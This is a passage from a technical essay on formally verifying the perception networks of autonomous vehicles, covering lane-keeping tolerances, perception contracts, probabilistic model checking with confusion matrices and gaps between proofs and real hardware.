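| Highway, clear only | 0.40 m, proved | Left the lane, not proved | Left the lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | 0.11 m, proved | 0.26 m, proved | 0.16 m, proved |
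| Arterial, clear only | Left the lane, not proved | Left the lane, not proved | Left the lane, not proved |
| Arterial, all conditions | 0.59 m, not proved | 0.30 m, not proved | 0.67 m, proved |

On the highway, the proof's verdict matches the driving result in all six cases. $T$ was fitted on the same road, which favors agreement, but the highway verdicts don't change when $T$ varies within a range whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. The arterial road is the fairer test, and there the verdict matches the result in four of six cases.

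In the two remaining cases, fog and night, the network drove cleanly but could not be verified. Ghalan and colleagues found actual counterexamples, so loose bounds are not the reason. In these counterexamples, the strength of the fog or darkness changes from one position to the next so that every deviation pushes the car the same way. The average deviation then reaches 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, whereas it stays within the limit when the strength is the same along the whole road. The input set is too large here, because nobody needs to prepare for fog that thins and thickens every 14 m in the worst possible pattern. A set in which $s$ changes only slowly along the road would be more realistic, but it would make the positions depend on each other and the proof harder.

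### Failures at intermediate strength

The arterial network trained only on clear images deviates most at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. At full strength, its average deviation is 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 under low sun, so a test of the rendered images alone would have passed both. But the deviation reaches 1.01 of the tolerance at $s = 0.41$ in fog and 1.87 at $s = 0.60$ under low sun. A property has to cover the strengths between the ends of the range to catch these violations.

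Contrary to what Ghalan and colleagues say, these intermediate failures don't explain why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The car drove those laps with each condition at full strength, where the average deviation was within the tolerance, so the criterion missed two real failures at the strength they tested. The refusal of a proof was right, but for another reason. The fog result is also marginal, since its value of 1.01 would drop below 1 if $T$ were 1.83 s instead of 1.85 s. The low-sun result is much more solid.

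Averaging is a likely cause of the missed failures. The arterial lap has 133 positions, about 14 m apart. If the steering is wrong by ten times the tolerance at one corner, the car leaves the lane there, but the average over the lap rises by only 0.075 times the tolerance.

Averaging the error over frames predicted driving better than taking the single worst frame. Ghalan and colleagues first used the worst frame, but that criterion rejected networks that drove cleanly and put two cases in the wrong order, which no change of threshold could fix. One frame lasts 0.2 s. Even if nothing corrected the car's heading afterwards, an error in one frame would move the car only a fifth as far in 1.85 s as the same error held throughout. In practice, the next frames do correct the heading, and errors to the left and right cancel, so it takes an error that stays on the same side for a second or two to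 move the car out of its lane.

The tolerance also doesn't account for how far the car has already strayed. With the arterial network trained on all conditions, the car strays up to 0.40 m on a clear road, which leaves 0.27 m of the budget and would cut the steering tolerance to 0.0049. This may be why the proof succeeded for this network under low sun even though the car came right to the edge of its lane.

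### What carries over to lane estimates

The image family is the same as before. The lane stays in the same place in every blend, so the reference can be the true lane centre instead of the clean output, which makes the specification a correctness property.

The tolerance of 0.0120 applies only to one car at one speed, and at 50 km/h the same formula gives 0.0050. The budget in metres applies directly to a lane estimate. The fitted time of 1.85 s is needed only to decide how far ahead heading and curvature matter. This time depends on the controller, so it must be fitted again for each new car.

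A constant error also acts differently in the two outputs. When a steering network drifts, the next image shows the car off-centre, and the network may correct itself. When a lane network places the centre 0.3 m too far left in every image, the car settles there and nothing in later images contradicts it. An average over a whole lap would hide this if the error pointed left on one half of the road and right on the other. The averaging window should match the time the car takes to react. With $e_t$ for the lateral error in frame $t$ and $n$ frames in 1.85 s, a suitable condition is

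$$\left|\frac{e_t + e_{t+1} + \dots + e_{t+n-1}}{n}\right| \le B \quad\text{for every starting frame } t.$$

A verifier can check this condition from separate bounds on each frame. At 10 frames per second, the window holds 18 frames. If the error to the right is up to 0.9 m in one frame and up to 0.4 m in each of the others, the average is at most 0.43 m and the condition holds on that side, whereas a limit on the worst frame would not be met. A plain average weights all 18 frames equally, but an engineer who knows the controller's response can weight them by their effect on the car, and the condition stays linear.

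## Judging whether a proved property supports a safety claim

A proof shows that a network meets a condition on a set of images. A safety assessor has to decide how much this adds to the claim that the car won't hit a pedestrian or leave its lane. To judge the condition itself, the assessor can look for an output that meets it and still leads to harm, which would make the condition too weak, and for one that breaks it harmlessly, which would make the condition stricter than driving requires.

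Both tests can be run without the network. A box has only four unknowns, the positions of its edges, so a solver can search for values that satisfy both the property and a harm condition from the hazard analysis, such as a lower edge more than 7 pixels too high. For the pedestrian at 30 m and an IoU threshold of 0.5, the box around the upper half of the body satisfies both. At a threshold of 0.88, no box does, so a network that meets that threshold cannot place the lower edge more than 7 pixels too high for this pedestrian.

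| Property | Meets it, still leads to harm | Breaks it harmlessly | What makes it checkable | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU of at least 0.5 | Box around the pedestrian's upper half | Box twice as wide, lower edge 10 pixels too low | Sixteen corners give the exact worst case | The planner enlarges every box enough to cover the object |
| Enclosure with a size limit | Exact box, but an unnoticed camera tilt of 0.5 degrees turns 30 m into 36 m | Box that cuts off the top of the head | Linear inequalities on the edges | Flat road, known camera angle, visible feet |
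| Some candidate box detects the object | NMS deletes that box and keeps a worse one | No box in a single frame | Extra layers of minima and maxima | Post-processing keeps an adequate box for three frames |
| Every pixel keeps its clean class | Pedestrian labelled "road" in the clean image and in every noisy copy | Treetop pixels that switch to "sky" | Differences between raw scores | The clean labels are right |
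| Lateral error within the lane budget | Error of 0.5 m in every frame, plus 0.2 m of drift from the controller | Error of 0.9 m in one frame only | Linear once projected onto the road | The controller's own error fits in what is left of the budget |

Of the harmful cases, the half-height box and the mislabelled pedestrian are errors in the network's own output, so the developer can exclude them with a better property. The tilted camera, the deleted box and the drifting controller arise outside the network, so no property of the network alone can exclude them. The assessor should ask for separate evidence about the camera mounting, the post-processing and the controller.

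### The case for properties that are easy to check

A network can be stable and still wrong, but one argument for proving stability is that it is a minimum requirement for safety. A detector that loses a pedestrian when a few pixels change by one grey level can't be safe, even if it performs well otherwise.

Losing a pedestrian is a real failure, but a smaller movement of the box can break a strict stability limit and still be harmless. If the lower edge of a box may be up to 7 pixels too high or 10 pixels too low, two acceptable outputs can differ by 17 pixels. Every detector that stays within this tolerance meets a stability limit of 17 pixels, but may fail a limit of 3. The 17-pixel limit guarantees very little, however, since an edge that starts 7 pixels too high could rise to 24. A defender of easily checked properties can reply that the developer should compare the output with the label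 instead of with the detector's original output. The label is a constant, so verification gets no harder, and every failure is then an output outside the tolerance. I find this reply convincing wherever good labels exist, though the property is then no longer stability in the strict sense.

Another argument is that failures reveal faults, so a counterexample is useful for debugging even when the property has no link to driving. However, an error that stays the same under perturbation never counts as a failure, so a detector with no failures can still have faults. The usual remedy is to add the error on the labelled image to the output movement that the verifier allows, but this works only near labelled images. Some failures also don't point to a fault worth repairing. Some counterexamples for the steering networks needed fog that changed in the worst possible pattern along the road, and after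 Aubard and colleagues retrained the sonar detector on its counterexamples, it found fewer of the real walls.

Simple properties are also the easiest to share as benchmarks, which let developers compare verifiers on the same questions. The competition's YOLO benchmark has already drawn more teams to a detection property. But benchmarks can turn thresholds that nobody derived into standards. An IoU of 0.5 and a lane tolerance of 20 pixels are conventions, but a developer who reports results against them appears to have met a requirement.

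Replacing a conventional threshold with a derived one changes only one number in the output condition, so a verifier that can bound a box edge for the first can also bound it for the second. Changing the input set is less straightforward, because tuning a tool for independent noise on every pixel doesn't necessarily make it better at handling a moving camera or a pedestrian who takes a step.

Mitra and colleagues describe two earlier approaches that faced this trade-off. A 2018 white paper grouped a perception network's inputs into regions where the network behaved predictably, proved a property for each region and used these properties as a contract. The contract was guaranteed to hold but not necessarily enough to keep the vehicle safe. In the other approach, engineers write the contract by hand and then verify it. Mitra and colleagues doubt that people can easily write contracts that are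 both simple enough for current tools to verify and strong enough for safety.

### Joining perception to a proof about the vehicle

A perception contract states how wrong the perception output may be in each situation. In its simplest form, if the error stays within $E$, the controller keeps the car safe. More generally, let $s$ be the true state (positions and speeds) and $M(s)$ the set of estimates that the contract permits in that state. Let $R$ be a set of states without collisions, $x_{s,w}$ the image in state $s$ under conditions $w$, $h$ the perception system, $g$ the controller and $F$ the motion of the car over one time step. Two statements need proof:

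$$\text{Conformance:}\quad \forall s \in R\;\;\forall w \in W:\; h(x_{s,w}) \in M(s),$$

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad \forall s \in R\;\;\forall \hat{s} \in M(s):\; F(s, g(\hat{s})) \in R.$$

If both hold, a car that starts in $R$ is still in $R$ after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. The correctness statement does not involve images, so engineers can prove it with the methods they already use for vehicles without neural networks. The stopping-distance calculation for the example scene is a small proof of this kind.

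The permitted error can depend on the state. A 5 m limit at every distance is stricter than the stopping calculation requires. The car stops in time if, once the pedestrian is actually 25 m away, the estimated distance stays at or below 30 m. An overestimate of 20 m therefore does no harm when the pedestrian is 60 m away. Mitra and colleagues report that a single error bound works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary. For this reason, the contracts they survey are often decision trees, logical formulas or small neural networks.

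The hard part is establishing conformance, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines as the requirement that the contract over-approximates the real perception system in at least part of the environment. The paper reports that earlier work built such contracts from data and used them to prove that a car stays within its lane. Results of this kind prove correctness but only provide data in support of conformance, so an assessor should ask which of the two "verified" refers to.

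A developer can also choose the contract so that the proof about the vehicle succeeds, then check how well the data fit it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, adjust the contract using both the data and the safety requirement. They applied this method to a landing aircraft and a drone flying through a series of gates. They identified conditions in which the requirement holds, and found that a low sun could cause it to be violated.

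If the proof fails, engineers can try again with a narrower range of environmental conditions. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range, builds a contract for it and narrows the range until both statements hold. The result is a list of conditions, such as light levels and sun angles, in which the system is safe. The list is useful provided that someone compares it with the conditions in which the car will drive.

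A model of the camera also makes it possible to prove conformance. One method that Mitra and colleagues survey divides the vehicle's positions into regions from which the camera records exactly the same image, then follows each region through the controller. This method took about an hour for synthetic road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges. Akinwande and colleagues put a network verifier inside the loop instead of using a separate contract. At every time step, the verifier bounds the images that their generator can produce from the possible states, then the controller's actions, then the next states. Before this, they simulate many sampled runs and use more precise arithmetic to recompute any that end in a crash.

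*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the proof of conformance with conformal bounds on the perception error, calculated separately for different regions of the state space. A region where perception works well gets a tight bound, even if the error is large elsewhere. The method worked on a standard toy problem in which a car has to climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar.

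Checking a contract requires the true state, which is unknown while driving, so the contract cannot be used directly as an alarm. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* instead uses the contract's preimage, which is the set of true states that could have produced the current estimate. If the contract bounds the distance error at 5 m, an estimate of 35 m means that the pedestrian may be only 30 m away, and the car can brake for that distance.

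Some contracts come with a probability, whose meaning depends on how the contract is defined. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, a contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee. A simulated run satisfies the contract if the assumption implies the guarantee, so a run in which the assumption is false counts as a success. Suppose the assumption is "dry road in daylight" and the guarantee is "no crash". If 10% of runs meet the assumption and the car crashes in half of those, the contract still holds with a probability of 95%. An assessor should ask how often the assumption was true and how often the guarantee held in those runs.

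### Feeding measured error rates into a model of the car

When no error bound holds for every image, measured error rates can be used instead. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, study a car approaching a crossing. The car must stop in the last cell before the crossing if a pedestrian is waiting, and must not stop otherwise. At each step, the controller chooses a speed based on the detector's current output.

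Their starting point is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the detector reports class $y$ when the true class is $x$. Dividing each count by the total for its true class gives a probability $\mu(y \mid x)$. If $O(s_1,s_2)$ is the set of reports that make the controller take the car from state $s_1$ to $s_2$, then

$$\Pr(s_1 \to s_2) = \sum_{y \in O(s_1,s_2)} \mu(y \mid x).$$

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the exact probability, within this model, that the car meets the requirement.

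The first detector tested, a YOLOv3 trained on a different dataset, found 31 of 158 pedestrians within 10 m, and the car met its requirement with a probability of around 20%. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, repeats the analysis with PointPillars, a lidar detector that correctly reported 63% of 23,500 pedestrians in the nuScenes data. The chapter's sensitivity analysis suggests that the detection rate must exceed 99% for the car to meet its requirement almost always. Tuning a detector to miss fewer pedestrians doesn't automatically help, because it also makes the car stop for other objects, which violates the other half of the requirement.

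The result depends on what counts as one detection. A planner needs to know that there is a pedestrian at the crossing, not how many there are, so the chapter also counts statements such as "there is a pedestrian in this distance band". For objects up to 10 m away, the detector correctly identified 64% of individual pedestrians, but was correct for 72% of the bands that contained only pedestrians. The higher figure is partly misleading because lidar covers all directions around the car, so detecting a pedestrian behind the car can hide a miss in front of it. When the chapter divides each band into patches about as wide as a car, the figure falls to 65%. An assessor should use this figure because the patches match what the planner uses.

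The calculation can also run backwards, from the vehicle to the detector. In one example, the chapter requires the car to behave correctly for a pedestrian at distance $d$ with a probability of at least $0.99\,(1-0.1d)$, for $d$ from 1 to 10 units. Sampling many confusion matrices gives a lower limit of $1.58\,p - 0.622$ on that probability, where $p$ is the detection rate. Combining the two yields

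$$p \ge 1.02 - 0.063\,d, \qquad p \ge 0.6.$$

The detector must therefore find 96% of pedestrians at 1 unit and 71% at 5. A developer can test this, which makes it a far better requirement than a general accuracy score. The numbers are only illustrative, however. At 10 units the vehicle requirement drops to 0, so the detection rate can fall with distance, whereas a car at 50 km/h needs reliable detection at 30 m. The lower limit also comes from sampled confusion matrices, so a matrix outside the sample could violate it.

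The model treats the report at each step as an independent random draw. Real misses tend to come in runs, which can make the car less safe than the model predicts. The model also omits the tracker, which would make the car safer, and the chapter assumes that only the car moves.

### Conservative perception models

A confusion matrix can be wrong even about the average miss rate, because it comes from a limited sample. It also assigns one detection probability to a whole range of distances. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each probability with an interval that allows for both errors:

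1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin $s$, they compute a confidence interval $[\underline{p}_s, \overline{p}_s]$ for the average detection probability. To be 95% confident about 40 bins together, each interval needs a confidence of 99.875%.
3. They fit a smooth curve to all the data and measure how much it changes within the bin. They then widen the interval by this change $\delta_s$ on both sides, to $[\underline{p}_s - \delta_s,\; \overline{p}_s + \delta_s]$.

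In the synthetic test, the true detection probability is 62% at 30 m, 50% at 35 m and 38% at 40 m. A bin from 30 to 35 m therefore needs 12 percentage points of widening on each side, and a bin from 30 to 40 m needs 24. Narrower bins need less widening but contain less data, so their confidence intervals are wider.

The model checker then returns a lowest and a highest probability of safety. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the true probability lies between them if the real detection probability never changes by more than $\delta_s$ within a bin. That condition depends on the fitted curve having the right shape. They report that the condition largely held in their case studies and leave its theoretical analysis to future work.

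They tested the method on emergency braking for a stationary car in the CARLA simulator, with YOLO11 as the detector. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of 500 separate braking runs, which began 50 m away at 20 m/s. The interval from their method contained the true probability of safety for every bin width they tried. An estimate from plain confusion-matrix probabilities, as Badithela and colleagues use them, never contained it. Confidence intervals without the widening step contained it only for small bins.

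This is strong evidence against trusting a single computed probability. The crash rate is less informative, because the controller has no memory and releases the brakes whenever a single frame contains no detection. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow for general use, because the formula treats all frames as independent, even though each approach supplied about 360 frames and successive frames look alike. The obstacle was always the same red Toyota Prius, so we can't tell from the data how the detector handles other cars.

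### One model for each driving condition

Pooling all conditions in one confusion matrix hides the dangerous ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) builds a separate matrix for each condition. Its main case is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. TaxiNet puts the heading in the right class in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones.

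They call 20 time steps in one condition a scenario. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centre line or points more than 35 degrees away from it. The table shows the worst-case probability of failure over two scenarios when the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Light in the two scenarios | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
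| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data for both | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for bright conditions and far too low for dark ones. If the operator can restrict the aircraft to bright conditions, the separate models support a much stronger claim.

Each scenario has a compact summary, which makes long sequences cheap to analyse. A matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of ending in each safe state, and a vector $b$ gives the probability of failure from each starting state. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

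$$(A_1 A_2,\;\; b_1 + A_1 b_2).$$

The second part adds the failures in the first scenario to those in the second after surviving the first.

When the order of scenarios isn't known in advance, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that every scenario preserves. If each scenario then fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, any sequence of $k$ scenarios fails with a probability of at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For bright conditions alone, they prove a bound with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which gives 10% after ten scenarios and 63% after a hundred. For any mixture of bright and dark conditions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.306, and the bound exceeds 50% after two scenarios. These bounds are valid but not tight. For a simulated racing car on straight track, $\varepsilon$ is 0, so the bound stays at 0 however long the track is.

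The objections of Cleaveland and colleagues also apply here. Watson and colleagues use the measured rates without confidence intervals, and a single cell covers every position within 1.6 m of the centre line, which would be almost the full width of a road lane. They advise treating the computed probabilities cautiously, and the comparison between conditions is more useful than any one value.

An engineer can use a formal proof in such a model only if they know how often it applies. Suppose a verifier has proved detection for a set that contains 99% of the images in which a pedestrian stands 25 to 30 m ahead, and nothing is known about the rest. The detection probability at that distance is then at least 99%. Badithela's thesis chapter gives one in a million to one in a billion as the failure rates typically expected of safety-critical systems. Proofs alone could establish such rates only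 if the verified set contained almost every image the car will ever record.

### Gaps between the proof and the car

A proof applies only to images in its input set, and a set defined as slight noise around one photograph will probably contain no image from a later drive. A set defined by scene conditions is easier to connect to the road, because the car can measure some of those conditions. Mitra and colleagues describe a method for learning a monitor that uses quantities the car can observe to predict whether the car is about to leave its permitted conditions. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, concludes that measures taken before deployment are often not enough and presents monitoring during operation as a promising addition. A monitor can miss an unfamiliar image, so a safety claim that relies on one also needs evidence that the monitor works.

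An assessor should mark on a diagram of the software the point where the proved condition applies. Every step after that point, such as NMS, tracking or lane-curve fitting, needs its own proof or must be covered by the first one. The same goes for steps before the network. If the camera software sharpens and resizes the picture, a noise limit on the network's input is not a noise limit on the sensor.

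Many of the methods surveyed by Mitra and colleagues treat each image separately, but planners act on sequences of images. An assessor given a per-frame error rate should ask how strongly errors in neighbouring frames depend on each other.

A proof holds for one set of network weights. Developers retrain their networks as new data arrive, and how to transfer a proof to the new version is still largely an open question. For now, they have to rerun the verifier after each update.

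**Arithmetic.** Verifiers usually prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. A car's computer rounds after every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that in the common 64-bit floating-point format, when results are rounded down, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same image can produce slightly different outputs.

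For an ordinary network, the differences between the verifier's computation and the car's are normally tiny, and a margin of the kind Valot and colleagues calculate would cover them. Szász and colleagues show that the difference can be arbitrarily large in a network designed to produce it. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. A verifier with more exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it still analyses a different computation from the one in the car.

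A carmaker that trains its own network can therefore reasonably rely on a measured margin, but one that buys trained weights from a supplier has less reason to. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative whose rounding error has a known limit. A developer should also run the search for counterexamples on the car's own hardware and software, because any violation the search finds there is real.

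### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise although no part has broken, such as when a working camera network misses a pedestrian. Developers who follow the standard identify the scenarios that could trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from scenarios they have not yet discovered. A proof over a described set of scenes can support the argument about known scenarios. It adds little about unknown ones, for which developers need road testing and monitoring after release.

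ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles, calls for developers to derive a learned component's requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, and to support the claim that the component meets them with an organised argument and evidence. An assessor can check every step in the derivation of the 7-pixel limit on a pedestrian's lower edge, but an IoU threshold taken from a benchmark has no such derivation.
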